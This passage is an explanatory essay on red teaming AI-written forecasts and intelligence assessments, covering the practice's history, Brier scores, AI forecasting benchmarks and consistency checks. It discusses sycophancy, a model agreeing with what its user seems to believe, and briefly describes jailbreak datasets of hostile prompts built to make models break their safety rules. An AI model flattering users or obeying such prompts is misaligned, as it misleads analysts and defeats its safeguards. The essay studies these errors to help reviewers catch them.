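# Red teaming AI-supported forecasts and strategic analyses

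## What red teaming means and what it is asked to test

Red teaming means assigning outsiders to find flaws in a team's work, such as a war plan, a computer network, an intelligence assessment or a forecast. The practice developed in armed forces and intelligence services. Computer security specialists, and more recently AI companies, borrowed the name for tests of their own systems. A red team reviewing an analysis checks what the conclusions depend on, looks for interpretations of the evidence that the authors overlooked, and reports to the authors or to whoever has to act on the analysis.

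AI systems now write some of these papers. An AI-supported analysis is a forecast, assessment or planning paper for which an AI system did some or all of the searching, reasoning or writing. As with any analysis, the reader must decide whether to accept its key judgments, meaning its main conclusions. Readers would usually ask the analyst how they reached those judgments, but this works less well with an AI model, because it will give a fluent answer that may have little to do with how it produced them.

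### One name, three jobs

The oldest form of red teaming is playing the enemy. In a wargame, a few officers move the other side's forces. In an intelligence office, analysts try to reason as a foreign leader would, with that leader's information, fears and habits. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA manual of techniques for analysts dated March 2009, uses "red team analysis" in this sense, as a way to keep analysts from simply assuming that an adversary thinks as they do.

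Decision-support red teaming targets one's own side and doesn't require anyone to play a role. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines red teaming in this sense as the use of structured, creative and critical thinking techniques by someone independent, to help others make a better-informed decision or produce a more robust product. A government notice carried by Wired-Gov in April 2026 repeats the definition almost word for word. The Ministry says a red team subjects an organisation's "plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge".

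British and CIA usage conflict, so a group's label alone does not show which job it is doing. In British usage, a "red cell" takes on the viewpoint of an adversary or other important player, and the Ministry warns that people often confuse red cells with red teams. The CIA's Red Cell, however, mostly challenges American assumptions, so the British would call it a red team. They would give the "red team analysis" described in the CIA manual to a red cell.

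A two-day workshop at the Bundeswehr University Munich in July 2026 illustrates decision-support red teaming. Steven Rotkoff, a retired colonel and a founding member of the US Army's red team programme, led it. The university's *Better Decisions Through New Perspectives* (2026) describes how participants from the German armed forces, the foreign office and other security bodies mapped stakeholders, built scenarios and ran premortems, in which a group imagines that its plan has failed and works out why. Rotkoff's working principle was "Divergence before convergence", which means widening the view of the problem before narrowing the options.

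How independent the challenger has to be is less settled than the definition suggests. Earlier British guidance dealt with formal, separate red teams. The 2021 edition moves to what the Ministry calls a "red team mindset", in which individuals and teams apply quick versions of the techniques to their own problems. The Ministry gives three reasons for the change: formal teams take time to assemble, there is often no money or staff for them, and events move too fast for them. But a person who questions their own draft is not independent of it, and the Ministry itself advises using a separate team for the longer exercises if possible. When a reader is about to act on an analysis, it is more useful to define a red team strictly, as a group outside the team that produced the analysis whose task is to find weaknesses in the analysis.

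Model red teaming, which tests the AI system itself, is newer and since 2023 has probably been the best-known kind. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, adopt a definition in which participants interact with a language model "to help uncover incorrect or harmful behaviors". "Incorrect" could include factual errors, but practice focuses heavily on harm. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use the collections of prompts on which much of this testing depends. They contrast these collections, which are meant to provoke failures, with benchmarks for factual accuracy. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 500 hostile text strings meant to make a model break its own safety rules. Another, HarmBench, sorts its test cases under headings such as violence, hate and self-harm.

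Suppose a model gives no bad answers in any of that testing. A foreign ministry then asks it whether the coalition government in a neighbouring country will fall within twelve months. The model searches the news, finds six articles that predict a collapse, and writes four clear pages that put the chance at 90%. But five of the six articles are rewrites of one agency story, which relies on a single opposition politician. The model has treated one source with a stake in the outcome as several independent sources.

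The report is polite and harmless and cites everything, but its main conclusion is badly supported. Prompts about weapons or hate speech would not have exposed this fault, because it lies in how the model handled the evidence for this question. A good score on a test of factual accuracy would reassure the ministry a little more, but it describes average performance over many questions rather than performance on the ministry's single question. Conversely, a model that a determined user can trick into writing insults may still produce a sound assessment of the coalition.

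Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI developers have reduced red teaming from a critical-thinking exercise to a search for flaws in models, often after the important design decisions have been made. They propose extending it to the whole life of an AI system, from the first decision to build it through to its retirement. That would catch more problems, including a system that encourages its users to trust it too much. But it would still test the system rather than any particular analysis, so someone would still have to read the four pages about the coalition.

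### Where the practice came from

Majumdar and colleagues trace the "red" in "red teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop wargame by Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Red was also the adversary's colour during the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that ran simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States.

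Red teaming turned to testing an organisation's own assumptions after intelligence agencies were caught by surprise. Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing views after it failed to foresee the war of October 1973. William Colby, then head of the CIA, proposed a standing mechanism for devil's advocacy after the same war. Nobody put it into effect, but *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, an article on the CIA's website, credits the lessons of that failure with helping later efforts.

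The most prominent of the later efforts was the Red Cell. George Tenet, the CIA director, created it the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to *Impact of Intelligence Integration on CIA Analysis* (2021) by Peter Clement, a senior manager in the agency's analytic directorate from 2005 to 2013. In an account on the blog Isegoria, Tenet tells the group, "Tell me things others don't". He also wanted it to make senior officials uncomfortable. The cell was small, and its members were mostly experienced analysts from inside the agency. Robert Ovelmen, its co-chief just after the attacks, had joined the CIA in 1980 and had worked on the President's daily intelligence briefing, according to his biography in The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026).

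The cell began with terrorist threats and later covered most regions and subjects. Two of its memos from early 2010 are now public, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, a set of teaching notes, offers both as models for students. One is titled "What If Foreigners See the United States as an 'Exporter of Terrorism'?" The other, subtitled "Why Counting on Apathy Might Not Be Enough", is about West European support for the war in Afghanistan. Each memo explores what would happen if an assumption held by officials in Washington were wrong. In the first, the assumption is that terrorism is something other countries export, and in the second, that indifferent European voters would stay indifferent.

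The other great surprise was Iraq, where American and British intelligence had judged that Saddam Hussein possessed weapons of mass destruction, but nobody found any after the 2003 invasion. Clement recalls that the CIA's analysts carried out a major internal review of their errors. The *Analysis* chapter of a presidential commission's report later called the agencies' efforts to repair their methods "serious (although scattered)".

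The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* made it a legal duty to challenge intelligence analysis. It created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the intelligence agencies, and section 1017 gave the director 180 days to set up a process for testing what intelligence products report and conclude through "alternative analysis", for which the act gives "red-team analysis" as the common name. Agencies must do this only "as appropriate". The act sets no minimum number of products and has no provision for what should follow if the challengers turn out to be right.

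Section 1019 is more concrete. It provides for a reviewer who regularly examines finished products and who may not take part in producing any. The reviewer should ask whether a product

- drew on all the available intelligence
- described the quality and reliability of its sources properly
- expressed its uncertainty properly
- kept the underlying intelligence apart from the analysts' assumptions and judgments
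- included alternative analyses where appropriate.

Congress wrote that list for human analysts, but it applies almost unchanged to a paper written by a model. The 90% report on the coalition fails at least the second item.

The US Army built its programme in the same years, around the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, a school at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas. Majumdar and colleagues connect the school's founding with 11 September and the intelligence failures in Iraq, and credit it with turning an ad hoc practice into a teachable method. The method includes an exercise from the US Army's *Red Team Handbook* called "1-2-4-whole group", in which people think about a problem alone, then in pairs, then in fours, and only then all together, so that the most senior person does not set the answer at the start.

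The UK Ministry of Defence also uses Iraq to argue for red teaming. It concludes from the Chilcot Inquiry, which examined Britain's part in the war and reported in 2016, that officials had presented the intelligence on Iraqi weapons with "misleading and unjustified certainty". The Ministry sees "a strong argument" that red teaming could have produced a more robust analysis. That may be true, but nobody can test it, so Iraq is only weak evidence that red teaming works, though it is a good reason to try it.

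### The parts of an AI-supported analysis

A red team needs a more specific target than "the report". It helps to divide the coalition paper into its parts, in the order in which a person or an AI system produced them.

The first step is to define the question by deciding what counts as the government falling (a lost confidence vote, a resignation, an early election) and by what date. The next is to search for material. Someone then turns the material into evidence by deciding which documents are reliable, which are out of date, and which merely copy one another. Inference is the step from evidence to conclusion. For example, the smallest party has threatened to leave and its voters want it to, so it probably will. The analyst then puts a probability on the conclusion. Wording comes last and is less constrained than it should be, since the same 60% can be reported as "the government will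 probably fall" or "the government faces collapse."

The UK Ministry of Defence divides the work into four broader stages: information gathering, sense-making, decision-taking and planning. The first two roughly cover the steps from the question to the inference, and the Ministry puts unusual stress on making sure that a team is answering the correct question. The last two also matter for planning papers, because a plan can rest on a sound assessment and still be far too optimistic about what the planners can carry out.

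Mistakes at one stage of this chain carry into the later stages, which tend to make them harder to see. In the coalition example, the model made its mistake when it counted six articles as six pieces of evidence. The inference from there was reasonable, the probability followed from the inference, and the prose was fine, so a reviewer who starts with the prose will find nothing wrong.

A commercial model with web access can now do the whole chain from a single request, including deciding what the question means if the user has left it vague. Less is publicly known about how intelligence services use AI, and most of it comes from one speech. On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and that it had had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. Defense One's *CIA employees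 will get AI 'coworkers'* reported the speech. A week later, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further and described the report as written with no human involvement.

Those claims differ, because an officer can pick the question, choose the sources and set the format before AI generates a report, then check every line afterward. "Without human involvement" seems to exclude all of that, though it is hard to believe that nobody at the CIA chose the subject. Neither outlet gives the report's topic, the model behind it or what happened to it before it reached a reader. A red team would need all three, along with provenance, a record of where each claim came from, including which parts an AI system produced and from what sources. Without that record, the team can still challenge the conclusions, but it cannot tell at which stage a mistake was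 introduced.

Ellis said that AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms will sort incoming material, flag trends for human analysts, help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Semafor reports that he promised this across all the platforms within two years. He also said that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents and the agency will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". Britain's MI6, like the CIA, was already using AI in 2024.

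The plan gives AI a part in nearly every stage. Sorting incoming material is search, flagging trends already involves judging evidence, and editing is wording. People will still set the question, at least for the next few years. In Defense One's account, Ellis did not say who, or what, would estimate probabilities. He did say that the coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts", which is hard to reconcile with letting it help draft key judgments. A key judgment states the conclusion of an inference, so an analyst who starts from a drafted one has to work backwards to check whether the inference holds.

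Comparing drafts with tradecraft standards differs from the other items on the list because it is a form of review. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) established the standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015. They require analysis to be objective, timely, free of political considerations and based on all available sources. A tool that helps write a judgment and then helps check it against the standards does part of both the author's job and the challenger's.

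### Putting a number on a judgment

The probability stage needs some arithmetic, since it is the one stage at which a red team can measure past performance exactly.

A probability forecast assigns a probability to an event that will clearly either happen or not by a given date. The usual starting point is the base rate, which is how often such events have happened in comparable cases. If 30% of similar coalitions have fallen within a year, 30% is a sensible first estimate for the current coalition, and a forecaster who says 90% should explain why it is so different.

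Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rolls calibration and the ability to tell cases apart into one figure. For each question, take the gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average over all *N* questions:

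Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything always earns 0.25.

Suppose four forecasters each assess the same twenty coalition governments. Five of the ten that look fragile fall within the year, as does one of the ten that look stable. In total, six of the twenty fall, which matches the base rate of 30%.

| Forecaster | Says of the fragile ten | Says of the stable ten | Brier score |
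|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Base rate only | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Ignorant | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

In the careful forecaster's score, each of the ten fragile governments contributes 0.5² = 0.25, whether it falls or not, for a subtotal of 2.5. Among the ten stable governments, the nine that survive contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each and the one that falls contributes 0.9² = 0.81, for a subtotal of 0.90. The total is 3.4, which divided by 20 gives a score of 0.17.

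The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the governments did fall, but has told the ministry nothing about which ones to worry about. Good calibration is therefore not enough by itself. The overconfident forecaster sorted the fragile governments from the stable ones just as well as the careful forecaster did, but said 90% where 50% was right and ended up with the same score as someone who knew nothing. A red team could do a lot of good here just by asking why the forecaster said 90%, without finding any new facts about the twenty countries.

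One outcome cannot settle whether a forecast was reasonable. If a model gives a 90% chance that a coalition will fall and the coalition survives, the forecast may still have been reasonable, because one in ten such forecasts should fail. If the coalition falls, the forecast may still have rested on one politician's claim and five rewrites of it. A red team also normally works before anyone knows the outcome, when the forecast has no Brier score. It has to rely on the base rate, the forecaster's record on resolved questions, and the written reasoning.

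## The errors that AI-supported analyses contain

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

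### The Chinese ship

The analyst, who worked for a special operations command, asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. According to the gCaptain article *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and produced the conclusion that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

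The US military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board it, and aircraft took off. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation was due to start. They called the operation off after discovering that AI had helped generate the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board.

Officials exposed the error by finding out how the analyst had made the report. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone spotted a flaw in the text, and Schuler notes that its familiar format apparently made it look like a conventional intelligence product. The report presumably had no clear record of its provenance, since officials had to discover the use of AI for themselves. If it had named the chatbot and given the manifest entries behind its conclusion, the first reader could have made the same check before any aircraft took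 off.

All of this comes from people CNN does not name, four of whom described the episode. In the passages that Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes, two sources described the boarding party, and one of those two and another source described the aircraft. The most dramatic descriptions, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", come from a single source. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, had not responded either when The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) appeared. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The accounts also omit the names of the ship and the chatbot, and the reason officials took a second look.

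Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter cites "a public report" and refers to "potential AI-hallucination", and IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. The letter and the other news stories all go back to CNN, so counting them as separate confirmations would repeat the mistake of the model that counted six articles on the coalition. The outline of the story is probably right, since several people gave CNN compatible accounts, but it still rests on one news organisation's reporting.

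"Hallucination", the usual word for a model making things up, may also be the wrong word for this error. The chatbot could have invented an item that was never on the manifest or misread one that was. Or it could have read every item correctly and picked the most frightening explanation for ordinary industrial goods, since some pumps and valves have both civilian and nuclear uses. Anyone comparing the report with the manifest would catch an invented item in minutes, but would miss a mistaken explanation because every item would be there. It therefore helps to sort errors by the stage at which they enter an analysis.

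### Errors in the question and the search

Some analyses go wrong because the question presupposes its answer, so that nobody can reply without accepting something the analyst should be testing. "Why is the coalition about to collapse?" gets a list of reasons for collapse, and a better model will write a more persuasive list. "Will these parties still be governing together on 1 June?" leaves both answers open. Nobody has published the analyst's prompt about the Chinese ship, but its wording could have mattered a great deal. If a model is asked which items on a manifest a nuclear weapons programme could use, it will find some in almost any large industrial cargo.

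A question can also be neutral and still not address what the client needs to know. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains about gamesmanship in prediction markets, where people bet on events, over resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether an event counts as having happened. These rules can also cause trouble in an analysis when nobody is exploiting them. Suppose the prime minister resigns in March and the same parties form a new government a week later. The coalition has fallen under one definition but not under another, and a ministry that only wants to know whether its treaty will survive may not care which definition applies.

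Stale knowledge is information that used to be true. A language model learns from text collected up to some date and can get newer information only through a search or a document that the user supplies. Databases go out of date too. The senators' letter refers to press reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike in Minab, Iran. IANS notes that the senators gave no further operational details, so this is weaker evidence than the ship case. If the reports are right, the fault lay in the platform's data, and a newer model using the same data would have made the same mistake.

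Research on AI forecasting quickly becomes outdated. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that this was probably true at the time but that the models are now close. A model that found only the 2025 essay would give a ministry a well-sourced answer that was a year out of date.

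Planted sources are documents that someone publishes so that an analyst, or an analyst's search tool, will find them and treat them as reliable. The trick is much older than AI, but a model can read hundreds of pages for one paper without any person looking at who wrote them. In the coalition example, one politician persuaded one news agency, and rewrites of its story followed without further effort. Someone with more money could set up several apparently unrelated sites. Checking citations does not help much, since the cited page exists and contains the statement. The reviewer has to ask who published the statement, where they got it and what they stood to gain.

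### Errors in the evidence and the reasoning

Invented evidence is a fact, quotation or document that does not exist. Misread evidence is real but does not support the way the analysis uses it. The Chinese ship case is an example of one of these errors if the chatbot got an item on the manifest wrong. Counting copies of a story as separate reports is also a misreading, and basic probability theory shows how much harm it can do.

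It is easiest to work in odds. A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7, or 3/7. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how probable that evidence would be if the judgment were true, divided by how probable it would be if the judgment were false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The base rate for coalitions falling within a year is 30%. This example assumes that each independent news report of an imminent collapse has a likelihood ratio of 1.66, an invented figure that reproduces the model's forecast. Six independent reports would give odds of 3/7 × 1.66⁶, or about 9 to 1, which is 90%. But five of the six articles come from one agency story, so there are only two independent reports. The odds are then 3/7 × 1.66², or about 1.2 to 1, which is 54%. The miscount alone raises the forecast from 54% to 90%.

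Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what its user appears to believe or want, does similar damage. It can occur without a loaded question, because the model can infer the user's opinion from earlier in the conversation. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes a Princeton paper from February 2026 which found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour affected people much as giving them confirming evidence would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth".

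The odds formula gives the same result. An honest adviser might predict a collapse 80% of the time when the coalition is going to fall and 20% when it is not. Its prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4, which moves an analyst's estimate from 30% to 63%. A sycophantic adviser that has noticed the analyst expects a collapse might predict one 95% of the time, whether or not the coalition is going to fall. Its prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the analyst should stay at 30%. An analyst who cannot tell the two advisers apart will go to 63% in both cases. People may not be good at resisting an AI's influence. The same article mentions Wharton research in which users relied on an AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong.

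A missing hypothesis is an explanation or outcome that the analysis never considers. This error can occur even when all the evidence is genuine and the question is fair. Suppose a paper gives a 60% chance that a coalition collapses and a 40% chance that it carries on unchanged. If nobody thought of a third possibility, that the smallest party leaves and another replaces it, the paper in effect gives that outcome a probability of zero. If its real probability is 30% and the other two keep their proportions, they should drop to 42% and 28%. Readers see two percentages that add up to 100 and have no obvious reason to suspect that anything is missing. In the ship case, the obvious competing hypothesis was a legitimate cargo, and none of the published accounts indicates whether the report discussed it.

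Close reading probably helps least with this error. A reviewer can follow every citation in the coalition paper and never find the third outcome, because no citation leads to it. Someone has to think of it independently, ideally before reading the draft.

### Errors in the probability and the advice

A model can collect good evidence and reason sensibly, then attach the wrong number. Poor calibration of this kind is one of the few errors here with a mechanical remedy. *Platt scaling* takes a forecaster's past probabilities and outcomes and fits a correction, which then applies to new forecasts. One common version works on the logarithm of the odds, where *p* is the forecaster's probability and *q* the corrected one:

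log odds of *q* = *a* × (log odds of *p*) + *b*

The fitting procedure picks the numbers *a* and *b* that would have worked best on past forecasts. The overconfident forecaster of the twenty coalitions said 90% for the fragile governments, half of which fell, and a correct 10% for the stable ones. With *a* = ½ and *b* = −log 3, the correction takes the square root of the odds and divides it by three. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1 and then 1 to 1, so 90% becomes 50%. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3 and then 1 to 9, so 10% stays at 10%. The corrected forecasts match those of the careful forecaster, and the Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.17.

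The correction has a large effect in practice and can make a model look better than it is. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, discusses a language model that beat a crowd of human forecasters only after Platt scaling, which the researchers did not apply to the crowd. The model's searches may also have turned up some of the answers in articles with wrong dates. The model evidently had useful information, but anyone relying on its uncorrected probabilities would have done better to use the crowd's. A ministry with one paper from a model with no record cannot apply the correction, because it has no past outcomes from which to fit *a* and *b*. It can still run a consistency check, which tests whether a model's answers to related questions obey the rules of probability.

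Forecast scores do not detect a consistent lean in policy advice, where a model recommends one kind of policy across many situations more often than those situations justify. For example, a model that leans towards escalation might advise a tougher response to a suspicious ship, a border incident and a trade dispute, and each analysis might look reasonable by itself.

A lean in a model's recommendations shows only when someone compares many of them. Simulated crises are useful for this because an experimenter can run the same crisis repeatedly and change one detail, such as which country moved first. Deciding what counts as a lean is difficult because international crises have no agreed correct answers. If a model gives tougher advice than a panel of diplomats, either the model or the panel could be biased. It is easier to show that a model treats two countries differently for the same action.

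### How accurate AI forecasters have become

Despite these errors, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions with a clear outcome and a deadline.

Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and others are generated automatically from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflict. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, notes that the models cannot have memorised the outcomes because these are unknown when the models answer.

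That is an advantage over a backtest, in which researchers ask a model about events that have already happened and try to hide the outcomes from it. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a backtest over two rounds of ForecastBench, in which the system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecaster median. The researchers reported leakage in 1.65% of search results. They also ran a live test on 64 markets, but said this was too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from that of the market consensus.

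In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material on each, and discards what is irrelevant or old. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and sets the final probability. The filtering should help with stale knowledge, and the smaller questions give the system more chances to find a hypothesis it would otherwise miss.

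Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions, which no AI system had done before. Market questions often concern one-off events that call for judgment, so they are closer to strategic analysis than questions about next week's share price are. On the database questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the result, disputes the comparison. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different ones since. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* likens the comparison to a race that one side left two years ago. The institute says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.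 Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions reward access to data more than judgment, and that because new entries arrive every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

Another problem with the market questions is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, which they could simply copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the leaderboard as of 11 August, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than the price they were given. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number tested. Without the correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters with no skill beyond the market's would appear to beat the price by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. So the two may well be level, but there is no clear evidence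 that either adds information to the market price.

The online forecasting platform Metaculus offers a more direct comparison because its professional forecasters compete against bots each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest scores. A score of zero means that a team of the ten best bots did as well as the professionals, and a negative score means that the team did worse.

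| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap between the two teams is tiny. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The humans were forecasting in the same season, so Good Judgment's complaint about old human forecasts does not apply, and this result is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench. People keep a small edge in the individual rankings, where four of the ten professionals beat every bot, but that edge is also shrinking. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

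However, the choice of bot matters a great deal. When Wilson combined all 274 bots into one team, the team scored −12.08. Combining them did not cancel out their mistakes, as it might have if the mistakes were independent, though weak bots could also have lowered the average. An organisation that buys a forecasting system without checking its record has no reason to expect it to perform as well as the top ten.

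In the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, a bot called laertes led on 20 August with 661 points, against 621 for the best human. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, counted five AI agents in the top ten. By November, Alexander was writing that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on traditional questions. He estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which an analyst is more likely to have at hand, were about six months behind the specialised systems.

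Besides asking traditional forecasting questions, a ministry wants to know what would happen if it took a particular action. Alexander lists conditional forecasts of this kind among the remaining challenges, and they are hard to score. Suppose a model gives the coalition a 60% chance of falling if the ministry suspends aid and a 35% chance if it does not. The ministry will either suspend the aid or continue it, so only one of the two forecasts can be checked against an outcome. The 25-point difference between them, which the decision depends on, can never be checked directly. A model's excellent record on elections and interest rates is some reason to take that difference seriously, but it is weak evidence that the number is right.

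### Better forecasters, but not better-informed people

Analysts can also make errors when the AI they use is accurate. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* describes an experiment in which 348 participants evaluated two startups and predicted which would be more successful. Some worked under time pressure and others did not, and some participants in each group used a language model.

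The researchers measured how participants thought about the problem as well as whether they got it right. Breadth was the number of different kinds of factor a person considered, and depth was the amount of detail within each kind. Someone who has noted a startup's large domestic market adds depth by mentioning its large foreign market, and breadth by mentioning fierce competition in the industry. The researchers also measured consensus, or how closely a person's picture of the problem resembled everyone else's. They expected the language model to make people's thinking broader, shallower and less alike.

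Using the model significantly changed how participants represented the problem, but neither the model nor time pressure significantly changed how well they predicted the outcome. Further analysis found that using the model increased information overload and weakened participants' sense that the reasoning was their own.

The result does not rule out a modest benefit or harm. If half the participants used the model and each prediction was either right or wrong, a difference in success rates would have had to be about ten percentage points to be statistically significant. Choosing between two startups is also very different from writing an intelligence assessment with a specialised forecasting system. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to judge an AI-supported analysis by how many considerations it covers. It also raises a difficulty for red teams, because analysts who feel that the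 reasoning is not really theirs may abandon it more readily under questioning but may also be unable to explain it.

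## How to test an AI-generated forecast

A red team can test a model's forecast in ways that would not work on a human analyst's. It can ask the model the same question fifty times in fresh conversations, so that no answer depends on earlier ones, whereas an analyst would remember the first number and defend it. The team can also give the model different evidence and see how much the probability changes.

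In an invented example, a foreign ministry asks a model on 1 January about a war between two neighbouring states. The model gives a 35% chance of a ceasefire by June. In separate conversations, it gives a 72% chance of no ceasefire by June and a 40% chance of a ceasefire by March.

### Settle the question and find a base rate

Suppose a model gives a 35% chance of a "ceasefire by June". It is unclear whether a truce would count if one side ignored it, if it covered only one city, or if it collapsed after two days. "By June" could also mean before the month starts or before it ends. The red team therefore writes a rule for deciding the outcome: both governments must announce a general halt to the fighting, and it must take effect on or before 30 June. The team then asks the model again with the rule attached, because the model may have interpreted the original question differently.

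Gaps like these are common even on forecasting sites. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) collected more than 500 questions from Metaculus and Manifold for *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, and only 242 passed a check for faults such as vague rules or a title that did not match the details.

People can also misapply a clear rule for settling a question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the prediction market Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or in disputed ways, and that an AI search tool got 1–5% of outcomes wrong when researchers used it as the judge. For unlikely events, errors at that rate can produce more false "yes" rulings than correct ones. If 3% of rulings are wrong, an event with a true chance of 1% will be recorded as happening nearly 4% of the time.

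The team next works out the base rate. Suppose it finds fifty comparable half-years of war, and ten of them brought a ceasefire. That gives 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The model's forecast of 35% means odds of about 1 to 1.9, so its evidence has to multiply the odds by a little over two. Instead of asking "why 35%?", the team can now ask more specifically which facts in the file would be twice as likely to appear if a ceasefire were coming as if it were not.

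The base rate also gives a rough figure for March. If ceasefires are equally likely at any time, a 20% chance over six months means a chance of 1 − √0.8, or about 11%, over three. The model's 40% is nearly four times that. A team that counted only wars with an outside mediator might start from 30% over six months, but no reasonable choice of comparable wars is likely to justify 40% for March.

Models that read the news seem especially prone to forecasting above the base rate. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, built three forecasters from small open models and gave them 500 questions with known outcomes, plus an archive of 17.4 million news articles to search. The answer was yes for only 15% of the questions. Always forecasting 15% would have given a Brier score of 0.127 (lower is better), but the three forecasters scored between 0.184 and 0.250 when using the articles.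 Their average forecast rose from 20% with no articles to 46% with three to five, perhaps because newspapers write about events that might happen and seldom report when they don't.

The best of the three had instructions to weigh base rates heavily and not to treat coverage of a possibility as evidence for it. It also filtered articles more strictly, so the instructions may not fully explain why it did best. These models are far weaker than the systems that now rival the best human forecasters, and a stronger model may drift less.

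### Ask logically related questions

The model's two June answers add up to 107%, which is a fault because exactly one of the two events will happen. If each probability is the price of a bet that pays 1 when the event happens, someone who sells both bets collects 0.35 + 0.72 = 1.07, pays out exactly 1, and keeps 0.07 whichever event happens.

The March answer also fails because any ceasefire by March counts as a ceasefire by June, so March cannot have the higher probability. A trader can sell the March bet for 0.40, buy the June bet for 0.35 and keep the difference of 0.05. If a ceasefire comes by March, the two payouts cancel. If it comes between April and June, the trader collects another 1. This depends on the rule the team wrote. If the question had been whether a ceasefire would be in force on 30 June, the March figure could be higher without contradiction, because truces break down.

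In the consistency study, Paleka and colleagues used ten checks of this kind, five of which are below. For the last two, the red team also asked the model about peace talks. The model gave a 50% chance that talks open by March, a 60% chance of a June ceasefire if they do, and a 10% chance if they don't.

| Check | Rule | The ceasefire forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 35% + 72% = 107%, fails |
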